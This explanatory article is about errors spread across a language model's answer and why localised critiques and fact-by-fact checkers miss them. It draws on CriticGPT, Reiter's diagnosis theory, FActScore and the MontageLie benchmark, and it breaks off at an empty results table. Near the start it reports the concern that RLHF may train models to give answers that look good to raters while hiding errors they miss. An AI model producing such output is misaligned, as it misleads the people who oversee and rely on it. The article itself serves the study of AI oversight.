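# Errors spread across a model's answer and why localised critiques miss them

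## How does a critic review an answer, and why does it point at one place?

A person or another model has to check the answers, summaries and programs that a language model writes. Reviewers usually point to where a fault is, such as a wrong date in the second sentence or a missing check on line 14, but some faults have no single location.

Suppose a visitor has from one o'clock until six to see a town, and asks a model for a plan. The answer recommends a two-hour castle tour, then two hours at the museum, then a boat trip of an hour and a half. All three durations are correct and all three stops are worth the time, but together they take five and a half hours, before any walking, and the visitor has five. No single sentence shows this, so a reader has to add up the durations and compare the total with the time given in the question. Even then, the reader has no particular reason to mark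 the boat trip as the mistake, since dropping the castle or the museum would also fix the plan.

A fault like this is a spread-out error, which roughly means that a reader cannot recognise it, or cannot repair it, by looking at a single part of the answer. Some researchers call these errors "dispersed", "distributed" or "delocalised". A wrong figure for the length of the castle tour would be a local error, which a reader can recognise and repair in one place.

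### Why developers built critics

A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and writes what is wrong with the answer. OpenAI became interested in critics because of how it trains chat models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid contractors rate several answers to the same question. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjusts the chat model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. The training therefore doesn't penalise faults that the contractors overlook, and may even reward them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warned that models may learn to produce answers that look good to people but contain errors that people systematically miss.

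The research behind that post, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), measured how much people miss. Labelers looked for flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. Working alone, they found something to criticise in 54% of the model-written summaries. Labelers who saw eight model-written critiques beside each summary found something in 78%. A person had written some of the other summaries to hide a serious flaw. Unaided labelers found that flaw 27% of the time and aided labelers 45%, so even with help they missed it more than half the time. To check whether labelers were just accepting bad critiques from the model, the people who had written the deliberately flawed summaries judged each criticism. They considered 73% of the unaided labelers' criticisms valid, and 71% of the aided labelers'.

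Saunders and colleagues told labelers to make each critique as specific as possible and "relatively atomic", meaning that it should not lump unrelated problems together. In one variant of the data collection, labelers also had to highlight text. They highlighted words in the summary for complaints about accuracy or coherence. For complaints about coverage, where the summary leaves out something relevant, they highlighted the source passage because the summary had no words to mark. Most of the model-written critiques concerned coverage, so even in 2022 the most common complaint did not correspond to any line of the answer.

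The team also set four artificial tasks, where each critique identifies one small, exact error. A critique of a sum names one wrong digit. A critique of an alphabetised list names a missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order. In a reading test, it names one wrongly answered question. In the fourth task, a model must assign true or false to variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds, and the critique names one clause that fails.

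Critiques have good reason to target something small, because a critique helps a rater only if it is easier to check than the answer. Saunders and colleagues chose their artificial tasks by that criterion. They compare the rater to a verifier in complexity theory, who only has to recognise a flaw that someone else has pointed out. A complaint about one line is about as easy to check as a complaint can be. But a flaw that is easy to confirm may still be hard to fix. In the logic task, a rater can confirm that a clause fails by looking up three values, but changing one of them may break another clause.

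In a localised critique, each complaint points to one quoted passage, line, step or statement. Recall and precision measure how well any critic does, whether or not its complaints are localised. Recall is the share of real faults that the critic reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real faults. If an answer has five faults and the critic makes eight complaints, four of which each identify a different fault, recall is 4/5 (80%) and precision is 4/8 (50%). A critic that complains more tends to gain recall and lose precision.

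To measure recall, somebody must already know the five faults. A critic loses no marks for missing a fault that isn't on the testers' list, so a test made up of local errors can give full marks to a critic that never notices any other kind. Testers often make their list by putting faults into answers on purpose, and the work on CriticGPT began with these planted errors.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

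*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that critiques code. The model is long out of date, but its training is still worth following stage by stage because choices at each stage affect which faults the critic reports.

The data consisted of questions people had asked ChatGPT and answers that were mostly Python code. The answers were short, and 95% of those in the training data had 660 tokens (word fragments) or fewer. The contractors came from the pool that already rated ChatGPT's answers, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

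1. A contractor edits an answer to plant a subtle bug and writes a description of it, as if they had just caught it in code review. The contractor also runs an existing critic on the altered code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts (OpenAI did not enforce this strictly).
2. Models write several critiques of the altered answer. Each critique consists of quotations from the answer with a comment after each quotation.
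3. The same contractor compares four critiques side by side, three from models and one made out of the contractor's own description. On a scale from 1 to 7 the contractor scores whether each critique points out the planted bug, whether it misses any other clear and severe problem, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
4. OpenAI trains a reward model to predict the overall rankings, and then uses reinforcement learning to push the critic towards critiques that the reward model scores highly.
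5. When the finished critic reviews an answer, a search procedure generates many critiques and selects one.

In one published example, a user asks for a function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT quotes that line and comments that the check is insecure, because a directory with a similar name would pass it. A file in "/safedir-old", for instance, would pass. The layout works well here because the fault is in one line and a better test in that line fixes it.

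The search in the last stage makes direct use of the layout. The procedure appends to the unfinished critique the marker that opens a quotation, which leaves the model no choice but to quote something from the answer. It samples four continuations, scores them with the reward model and keeps the best two. From each survivor it strips the ending, deletes the last paragraph if that paragraph quotes nothing, appends the marker again, and samples four more continuations. This goes on for four rounds. The first round gives 4 candidates, and each of the other three gives 2 × 4 = 8, which makes 28 in all. In general, with n continuations per draft, k surviving drafts and d rounds, the number of candidates is

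n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28.

Out of the 28 the procedure picks the critique with the highest value of

reward score + b × number of quotations,

where b is a bonus that the user of the critic can set. A bigger bonus yields longer critiques, with more recall and less precision. At OpenAI's default setting the winning critique had four quotations on average.

### What CriticGPT achieved

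OpenAI reported a 63% preference rate for two different comparisons. The paper's abstract gives it as how often contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives it as how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Both are correct, since the detailed results are 62.8% against people and 62.7% against ChatGPT. These results are for naturally occurring errors, which ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier rater had caught. On planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

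The human reviewers spent a median of around fifty minutes on each critique and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' shortfall mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, then to the difficulty of some bugs. People who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did alone.

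OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Separately, a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique and lowered the rating by a similar amount only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critique's benefit, because the 24% comes only from answers that the critic had flagged. Still, the results show that many "flawless" ratings were wrong and that a critic can find some of the faulty answers.

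### Where the method favours local errors

If a contractor plants a bug by changing one line, anyone can fix it by changing the line back, even if a reader must compare that line with a distant function to notice anything odd. To plant an error that can't be fixed in one place, the contractor would have to change several places together and then explain the result in a review comment. Contractors were neither asked to do this nor forbidden to, though the requirement that a critic should sometimes miss the bug may occasionally have encouraged it.

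The bugs that contractors plant affect which errors the critic learns to report. Before OpenAI added the search, CriticGPT did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to the critic having learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Spread-out errors were probably rare there too, and if so, training would have taught the critic to leave them out.

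The ratings also pushed critics toward pointing at one place. Raters agreed far more on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. On ordinary low-rated answers, where they had no bug description, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. When OpenAI trained critics without any planted bugs, those critics did much worse, and the team suspects this was because the noisier ratings had produced a worse reward model. The clearest training signal therefore came from faults that one person had described in advance and another could check for. A correct complaint about a conflict among four functions that nobody had described would have depended on the noisier ratings.

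The layout also favours local criticism, because each comment follows a quotation and concerns that quotation. A judgement on the whole answer would naturally go in a closing paragraph, but the search deletes any closing paragraph without a quotation from each draft it extends, though one can still appear at the end of the finished critique. The search also adds a bonus, b, for each quotation. Suppose critique A makes four small complaints, each with a quotation, and critique B uses one quotation to make a single complaint, that two functions use incompatible units. B wins only if its reward score exceeds A's by more than 3b.

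That last argument is weaker than it looks, because B could quote both functions, and then a lead of just over 2b would be enough. A complaint that quoted five passages would get a larger bonus than A does. The search favours quotations, and a critique may quote every place involved in the fault.

Another published example shows that the layout does not entirely exclude such faults. A person's program encrypts a message in one function and decrypts it in another. The encryption method produces a tag that lets the recipient detect tampering, but the first function discards the tag and the second decrypts the message without checking it. CriticGPT quotes the line in the first function and comments that skipping the tag leaves the message's integrity unverified. McAleese and colleagues caution that at least one comment on this program is a hallucination, without saying which, but this complaint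 is sound. Repairing the program means changing both functions, so that the first passes on the tag and the second checks it. The critic reported the fault at only one of these two places, so a developer who fixed only the quoted line would still have an insecure program.

The tilt towards local errors is an inference from the design. The inference is fairly strong for the planting and the rating, and weaker for the layout and the search. OpenAI did not test it experimentally, and nobody knows how many spread-out errors CriticGPT would have caught. McAleese and colleagues list as a limitation that complex bugs can extend over many lines and may be hard to localise or explain, and write that "we have not investigated this case". OpenAI also wrote in its post that the work "focuses on errors that can be pointed out in one place".

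OpenAI gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked them to pick the working one within twenty minutes without running any code. Critiques did not help significantly. This result is not evidence that critiques miss spread-out errors, although a failed contest solution may well rest on a wrong idea rather than a wrong line. The team did not sort the failures by kind, and it used an early critic without the search. It also offers a different explanation, that it had used far more computation to find the solutions than to criticise them.

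A model may also be able to detect that an answer is bad without being able to locate the flaw. Saunders and colleagues looked for this by comparing two uses of the same model, one as a judge that only decides whether an answer has flaws and one as a critic that has to identify a flaw. The judge did better on summaries and the logic task, and the critic did better on sums and the reading test. Four tasks are too few to show whether critics do better when a critique names a single digit or question, as it does for sums and the reading test. The judge may also have had an unfair advantage on summaries, where it could have recognised a careless writer by style. Later results also count against any simple ranking of the two. In the tenth of cases where McAleese and colleagues' best judge was most confidently wrong about whether code contained a planted bug, the critics still caught the bug about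 54% of the time.

### What code reviewers read and report now

Developers today mostly use critics to review pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a shared program. Demand for these critics has grown because models now write code faster than colleagues can read it. Smith (2026) described this bottleneck in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, when Anthropic launched its newest reviewing agents in November 2026. Human review was already slow. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review was often hours.

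The biggest change since CriticGPT is that the reviewer can read more of the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that CriticGPT had served simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. They wrote that most earlier attempts at automatic review had given the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. OpenAI's newer reviewer can search the whole repository (all of a program's files) and run code. In their tests, a GPT-5 model with this access caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. This access removes one obstacle to finding spread-out errors, because a reviewer can't detect a conflict with a file it hasn't read.

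Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a team of agents look for bugs in parallel and then try to weed out false alarms. Its best example concerns TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. Engineers had changed some encryption code, and the reviewer found an older bug next to the change, a data type mismatch that silently wiped a store of encryption keys at every sync. Someone who read only the changed lines would have had no reason to look for it.

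A reviewer can also read a team's written rules. Renaming an event in one program may compile without errors and still break another program that listens for the old name. A written rule can record that dependency, which the changed code doesn't show. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that, in its own test, reviewers with such rules recovered 98% of the required findings, compared with 58.3% for a baseline. AgentPedia (2026), a guide for developers, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of cases or the model version.

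What reviewers report has changed less. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for precision, on the ground that developers stop using a noisy tool. They want findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Some invented numbers show how this rule treats a spread-out error. Suppose a missed bug does 10 points of harm and a false alarm does 4. If a one-line finding is 80% likely to be right and takes 1 point of effort to check, reporting it is worth 8 − 1 − 0.8 = 6.2. A finding that involves three files may be only 50% likely to be right and take 4 points of effort to check. Reporting it is then worth 5 − 4 − 2 = −1, so the reviewer should keep quiet. If missing the bug would do 20 points of harm, reporting the same finding is worth 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, so the reviewer should speak up. Spread-out errors can still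 be worth reporting under this rule, but they have to be more serious. OpenAI makes the opposite trade-off in the automatic checks it uses while training models, accepting false alarms in order to catch more errors.

Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. This is decent evidence that the comments are useful, but it doesn't cover faults the reviewer didn't comment on. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the reviewer posts only problems in its two most serious classes.

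Each comment still points at one place. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for teams that want to run the reviewer on their own systems, specifies an output format in which every finding must have one file and one range of lines, with no field for a second location. The instructions tell the model that a comment with a wrong line number will be rejected. Anthropic's reviewer also posts each finding on the lines where it found the problem, according to *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*.

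Both companies also let the reviewer comment on the whole change. At launch, Anthropic's reviewer added one overview comment to its comments on single lines. OpenAI's form requires a verdict on the entire change, "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", with a free-text explanation. Each finding also contains free text, so it can mention other files. A reviewer that finds a conflict between two files can therefore attach a comment to one and name the other in it, file two findings that each describe one side of the conflict, or explain the conflict only in the overall verdict.

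## What does it mean for an error to be spread across an answer?

A code reviewer that finds a conflict between two files but can report only one location must choose a file. The choice is partly arbitrary because "where is the error?" can mean either which parts of the answer a reader must look at together to see that something is wrong, or which parts someone must change to fix it.

A simple mistake can be seen in one part of an answer, and changing that part fixes it. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) has models name the one wrong token in a faulty answer, and its instructions include the example of an answer that gives Lyon as the capital of France. A reader who knows the capital can see that "Lyon" is wrong, and replacing it with "Paris" corrects the mistake.

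A reader has to add up three visits to see that the visitor's afternoon is overfull, but can fix it by dropping one. In the encryption program that CriticGPT reviewed, the line that discards the tag is enough to show that the program is insecure, but a developer has to change two functions to make it secure. Both errors are spread out, but a reviewer has to compare parts of the answer to find the first, and keep looking after finding a bad line to catch all of the second. In its 2024 post, OpenAI mentioned mistakes "spread across many parts of an answer" without defining them, giving an example, or separating how much of an answer a reader needs to see the error from how much has to change to fix it.

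### Conflict sets and repair sets

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, separated the question of whether a device is faulty from the question of which components are broken. He asked how to answer the second question from a description of how the device should behave and an observation that it behaved differently.

One of his examples has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier receives 3 and 2, so each should output 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A2 does, but A1 outputs 10.

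At least one of M1, M2 and A1 must be broken, since A1 would output 12 if all three worked. Less obviously, at least one of M1, M3, A1 and A2 must be broken too. If M3 and A2 both work, M2 must have output 6, because A2's total is right, and in that case M1 and A1 can't both be working. Each of these two groups is a conflict set, meaning a group of components that cannot all be working, given the description and the observation. In symbols, {c₁, …, cₖ} is a conflict set if

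SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₖ)}

is inconsistent. SD is the description of the system, OBS is the observation, and ¬AB(c) means that component c is not abnormal. A conflict set is minimal if it stops being a conflict set as soon as it loses any member.

A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that, if broken, would account for the observation. The device has four diagnoses: M1 alone, A1 alone, M2 with M3, and M2 with A2. Reiter's main theorem is that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflict sets. A hitting set includes at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. M1 is in both conflict sets, so M1 alone hits both. M2 is only in {M1, M2, A1}, so a minimal hitting set that includes M2 must also include M3 or A2 to hit {M1, M3, A1, A2}.

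The theorem holds because the components in a conflict set cannot all be working, so a diagnosis must include at least one of them. Conversely, if a diagnosis includes at least one component from every conflict set, the components outside it contain no complete conflict set, so they can all be working.

Reiter also gave a procedure for listing the diagnoses. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989), in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, showed that one of its shortcuts could miss some diagnoses, and corrected it. The flaw did not affect the theorem. Later researchers often call the minimal conflict sets "minimal unsatisfiable sets" and the repairs "minimal correction sets". *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that, conversely, the conflicts are the minimal hitting sets of the repairs. In its example, item 4 is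 faulty by itself and items 1, 2 and 3 conflict as a group, so every repair changes item 4 and one of the other three.

He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) apply these ideas to language in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*. They look for the smallest groups of claims that cannot all be true, then delete at least one claim from each group. Neither they nor Reiter used the theory to define spread-out errors in a model's answer. That is a further step because an answer has a task to fulfil and may contain advice or code as well as claims, and people repair answers by rewriting and adding as well as deleting.

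In an answer, a conflict set is a smallest group of parts that cannot all stand, given the task and the facts. A repair set is a smallest group of parts whose change removes the fault. "Smallest" is used in Reiter's sense, meaning that no member is superfluous, so repair sets for the same fault can differ in size. An error is local if one part is enough to reveal it and changing one part is enough to remove it. Otherwise it is spread out. The definition of a conflict set includes the facts because, as He and colleagues warn, claims can be consistent with each other and still be false.

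What counts as a part of an answer depends on the reviewer. The error in the visitor's plan is spread out if the reviewer comments on single sentences, but local if the reviewer treats the whole itinerary as one item. It makes sense to define a part as the unit the reviewer attaches complaints to.

An error that can be fixed by several different sets of changes also has several defensible locations. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had three models, Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, find the error in chains of reasoning. All three chose the same step in 51% of cases and were within one step of each other in 74%, which the paper calls strong agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from errors that have no single location, and some probably comes from models being wrong, but we can't tell from these figures how much comes from each.

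More checking can also show that a fault is larger than it looked. Suppose an engineer measures the output of M2 in Reiter's device and gets 5, which means M2 is broken. A1 should then output 6 + 5 = 11, but it outputs 10, so M1 or A1 must be broken as well. A2 should also output 11, but it outputs 12, so M3 or A2 must be broken too. The smallest diagnosis has grown from one component to three. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only a wrong total at the end of an answer may assume that one change will fix it, then check the intermediate figures and find that it won't.

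### Three worked examples

A user has eight working hours in a day, and a model schedules three tasks that take three hours each. Any two of them fit, but all three take nine hours, so the only conflict set contains all three tasks. Each task is a repair set by itself, because moving any one of them to another day makes the plan possible. The theory identifies which tasks could change, but not how to change them. For example, cutting one task to two hours would also work.

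A reviewer that compared the tasks two at a time would approve all three pairs. He and colleagues prove that this can happen with any larger number of items. Their construction amounts to giving guests separate rooms when there is one room too few. With two rooms for Ann, Ben and Cleo, the three claims are that Ann and Ben, Ben and Cleo, and Ann and Cleo have different rooms. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Ten guests and nine rooms give 45 such claims, and dropping any one removes the conflict, so the conflict set has 45 members.

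Sometimes the right response to a conflict is to leave every part alone. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates a problem into constraints for a solver, a program that searches for a solution satisfying all of them. If none exists, the system shows the model a smallest group of constraints that conflict. The model can correct a constraint it mistranslated, or keep them all and let the system report that the problem is impossible. If the user had insisted on doing all three tasks that day, the correct answer would have been that they don't fit.

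A user gives a garden's measurements in feet and asks for five spreadsheet formulas, for the fence, the lawn, the soil and so on. The model writes each formula as if the measurements were in metres. Given the question, each formula is wrong by itself, so there are five conflict sets of one formula each. The repair must include a formula from every conflict set, so it includes all five formulas and has size 5.

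A localised critique can easily find one of these formulas. But if the user corrects only that one, the other four still treat the measurements as metres and give wrong results. The critique was correct, but a user who acts on it may believe the whole spreadsheet is fixed.

Reiter observes that engineers prefer diagnoses with a single fault because they normally expect components to fail independently. If five components each had a 1% chance of failing independently, all five would fail together one time in ten billion. That reasoning doesn't apply to the formulas, because one model wrote them all after misreading the question once. A reviewer who finds one formula in the wrong unit should expect the others to be wrong too.

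A user asks how to replace a light switch. The model describes the job accurately but never warns the user to turn off the power first. Every statement in the answer is correct, so the fix is to add a sentence.

Reiter's theory can't locate this error. If the description of a good answer doesn't require a warning, nothing is inconsistent, and the diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that nothing is wrong. If the description does require a warning, its absence contradicts the description whichever statements we assume are faulty, so no diagnosis exists. Reiter acknowledged a similar limit for circuits. His theory needs a fixed list of the components that might fail, so it can't handle bridge faults, in which two wires wrongly touch and form a connection that isn't on the list.

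Omissions also violate an assumption in the proofs by He and colleagues, that a set of conflicting claims still conflicts after more claims are added. This holds for contradictions, but adding a sentence can fix an answer that lacks a warning.

One way round the problem is to list what the answer should contain and treat each requirement as a part that may be missing. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) does something like this for formal problem descriptions written by models. If a model leaves out a constraint, the solver may solve the wrong problem without giving an error message. The paper's system therefore also compares the description with the original text, for instance by checking that the number of objects is the same in both. This works when the task includes the requirement. The user who asked about the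 light switch never mentioned a warning, so the reviewer has to know that the answer needs one.

A missing warning counts as a spread-out error, even though adding one sentence fixes it. The reader can't tell from any one statement that the warning is missing, because it might be in another.

### The kinds of spread-out error

Researchers have no standard list of the kinds of spread-out error. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (January 2026) reported no known earlier general taxonomy of language-model errors. Five kinds are worth distinguishing here because each requires something different from a reviewer.

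| Kind | Example | Parts that reveal the fault | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inconsistency | Three 3-hour tasks in an 8-hour day | 3 | 1 change |
| Misleading arrangement of true statements | A new director, then a fall in sales | 2 | 1 addition or a new order |
| Wrong assumption used throughout | Feet read as metres in five formulas | 1 | 5 changes |
| Omission | No instruction to turn off the power | The whole answer | 1 addition |
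| Small shortfalls that add up | Twenty costs, each £4 too low | 13 | 8 changes |

In a misleading arrangement, readers infer something false from true statements. An answer might report that a company replaced its director in March and that sales fell by a fifth that spring. Even if both statements are true and sales fall by a fifth every spring, many readers will blame the change of director. Because the statements don't contradict each other or the facts, a reviewer could describe the fault with a conflict set only by counting the likely inference as part of the answer, and reviewers may disagree about what readers will infer.

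Omissions are easier to find when the reviewer has a correct answer for comparison. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort faulty answers by type of failure, and one type was answers that lacked required components. Recognising these omissions depended on reference answers, which most users don't have. Without one, a reviewer has to work out what a complete answer would contain before looking for what is missing.

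Suppose an answer lists twenty repairs to a house at £96 each, when each will really cost £100. Nobody would object to a single estimate that is £4 too low, but the total is £80 too low, and the owner has only £50 in reserve on top of the estimate. Thirteen underestimates add up to £52, which is more than the reserve, but twelve add up to only £48. Every group of thirteen repairs is a conflict set, and there are 77,520 such groups. Correcting any eight estimates reduces the shortfall to £48, which the reserve covers, so every group of eight is a repair set, and there are 125,970 of those.

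Here a reviewer would do better to say that all twenty estimates are slightly low and that together they exceed the reserve, since asking which one is the mistake is pointless. The same thing can happen without numbers, for example in an essay where every paragraph drifts a little from the question. The reviewer then has no total to calculate and has to judge how much drift is too much.

### Errors that only look spread out

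An early mistake can make much of an answer wrong without being spread out. Suppose an answer says that a tank holds 420 litres when it holds 240, then uses the wrong figure correctly in four later calculations. All five results are wrong, but only the first contains a mistake. Likewise, if M1 in Reiter's device outputs 4, A1 is working properly when it adds 4 and 6 to get 10.

A useful test is to correct one part, redo whatever follows from it correctly, and check whether the error is gone. This fixes the tank answer, so its error is local, even though it has many consequences and five numbers may need to change. In the garden answer, correcting one formula leaves the other four wrong, so the error is spread across the answer. If the model had put the conversion in one cell that all five formulas used, the same misunderstanding would have produced a local error.

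Many unrelated local errors are harder to distinguish from a wrong assumption. An answer with a misspelled name, a wrong date and three other separate slips has five conflict sets of size 1 and a repair of size 5, just like the garden formulas. But the five faulty formulas share one explanation, "The measurements are in feet", whereas a reviewer can only list the five slips one by one. It is therefore reasonable to count a wrong assumption as one spread-out error when a single explanation covers every place where it appears. The reviewer has to make that judgement, because the sets are the same in both cases. The judgement affects how a tester scores a critic. A critic that reports one faulty formula has a recall of 100% if the tester counts one error, and 20% if the tester counts five.

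### Two borderline cases

A contradiction between two sentences is a borderline case of a spread error. Suppose an answer says at the start that a ferry takes 40 minutes and at the end that the crossing takes an hour. A reader who doesn't know the ferry has to compare the two sentences to notice the problem, and changing either one would make them agree. *Local Diagnosis*, a restatement of Reiter's method, gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which a single conflict between components Y and Z leads to two diagnoses, Y or Z.

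But the definition takes the facts as given. If the journey takes an hour according to the timetable, "40 minutes" is wrong by itself, and the error is local. The contradiction helps a reader without a timetable find it. In other contradictions, no fact settles which sentence is wrong. If one sentence in a plan tells two friends to meet at the north gate and a later one tells them to meet at the south gate, either gate would do, and neither sentence is wrong by itself. That error is spread out, although it is about the mildest kind, because a reviewer can find it by comparing sentences in pairs and report it by quoting one and mentioning the other. When He and colleagues planted contradictions among claims from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, each contradiction was between two claims, so their test provides little evidence about conflicts among three or more.

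The other borderline case is a program in which one failing test exposes a fault that needs edits in several places. Researchers on code inspection would call this fault delocalised. Suppose one function saves dates with the day first, and three others read them with the month first. A test saves a date, reads it back through one of the three and fails. The failure is an observation in Reiter's sense. It shows that the program is wrong but doesn't locate the fault.

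The saving function conflicts with each of the three reading functions, which gives three conflict sets of two functions each. The minimal hitting sets are the saving function alone and the three reading functions together. If nothing else depends on the date format, a programmer can fix the program by changing the saving function. If another company's software needs the day first, the saving function has to stay as it is. Each reading function is then wrong by itself, and the programmer has to change all three.

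Either way, a programmer could make the test pass by editing only the reading function it uses, but if the saving function stays unchanged, the other two reading functions will still misread dates. A repair set therefore has to satisfy the task, not just pass the test that exposed the fault.

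## What is missed when every statement is checked on its own?

A reviewer who looked up each duration in the visitor's plan would find all three correct, and might approve the plan without adding them up. Many automatic fact-checkers work similarly, splitting a text into single statements, checking each one separately and combining the verdicts. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes this method, fact-by-fact checking, as widely adopted among checkers that use language models.

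### How FActScore works

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that many later checkers follow, to measure the accuracy of biographies written by models. A single verdict on a whole biography would be too crude, since a long text usually mixes true and false statements. Even a sentence can be too large a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not.

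1. A model splits the text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each.
2. A person or a model checks each fact against a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia.
3. The score is the share of facts that the source supports:

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

Here y is the text, A is the list of its facts, C is the source, and the sum runs over every fact a in A. The bracket is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A text with 30 facts, 24 of them supported, scores 80%. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers.

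When people did the checking, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Checking each biography by hand cost about $4, so the team also built automatic versions of the check, the best of which came within two points of the human score for each system. The method is still in use, though those systems are long out of date. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version, and *VetScore* (2026) applies fact-by-fact checking to answers about animal health, weighting the statements by risk.

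Min and colleagues acknowledged that their formula is based on two assumptions, that every fact matters equally and that nobody could dispute whether the source supports it. They warned that the score may not suit text with intentional or implicit deception, and that it doesn't measure what a text leaves out. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. The biography still scores well because the facts it contains are accurate. A model can also raise its score by writing less, so they recommended reporting the number of facts alongside the score.

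Fact-by-fact checking copes well with only one of the five kinds of spread-out error, a wrong assumption used throughout. If a model mistakes feet for metres in five formulas, each formula fails its check, but the checker reports five failures and not the misunderstanding behind them. The checker can't catch a missing safety warning because there is no statement to check. Twenty estimates that are each £4 too low will all pass or all fail, depending on how much error the checker tolerates, and neither result shows the owner that the total exceeds the reserve.

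### The same facts in a different order

Suppose a source describes a dispute in which four things happened, in this order:

1. The landlord turned off the heating.
2. The tenant stopped paying rent.
3. The landlord changed the locks.
4. The tenant broke a window.

Most readers will conclude that the landlord started the dispute and the tenant reacted. Suppose a model summarises it this way: "The tenant broke a window. The landlord changed the locks. The tenant stopped paying rent. The landlord turned off the heating." In this version the tenant started it. The source supports all four statements in both versions, so both score 4/4.

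A better verifier wouldn't help, because the formula adds up the verdicts and their order doesn't change the sum. The two versions would also tie if the facts were weighted by importance, or if a single failed fact failed the whole text. The checker can catch a wrong order only if the text states the order, with a phrase such as "after the tenant broke a window", and the splitter keeps that phrase as part of a fact. The summary above doesn't state the order in words, so readers infer it from the sequence of sentences.

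*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from stories whose events have been reordered. In one example, Mike was violent towards Amy before they broke up, but the reordered version suggests that she provoked the violence by going out with another man.

The benchmark has 1,303 instances, 637 from summaries of books and 666 from summaries of television episodes. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. For each summary, gpt-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024) listed the events in chronological order, and a program then shuffled the list by a controlled amount. The measure of shuffling is

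shuffle degree = inversions / [n(n − 1)/2],

where n is the number of events and an inversion is a pair of events that has swapped order. Four events form six pairs. The summary that blames the tenant inverts all six, so its shuffle degree is 1. Swapping only the first two events would give 1/6, or about 0.17.

Each summary has four false versions. The "easy" one has a shuffle degree between 0.80 and 0.90, "medium" between 0.55 and 0.65, "hard" between 0.30 and 0.40, and "extreme" between 0.05 and 0.15. A story with ten events has 45 pairs of events, so the easy version inverts 36 to 40 pairs and the extreme version only 3 to 6.

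The model wrote the false summaries one event at a time and was told that each new event happened after everything already written. When it was given the whole shuffled list at once, it often failed to keep the new order. It also paraphrased the true and false summaries using other narrative techniques, such as flashback, without changing their meaning. Because a true summary may use a flashback, a checker can't pass the test by comparing the order of the sentences with the order of events in the source. Annotators examined 200 of the false summaries and judged that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of them at every level, and that the events themselves were intact in at least 98%.

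Checkers give each summary a score, and the user chooses a cut-off above which to accept it. The ROC curve plots the share of true summaries accepted against the share of false ones accepted, for every possible cut-off. The area under this curve, as a percentage, is the probability that a randomly chosen true summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A perfect checker gets 100, and one that guesses or gives every summary the same score gets 50.

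| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
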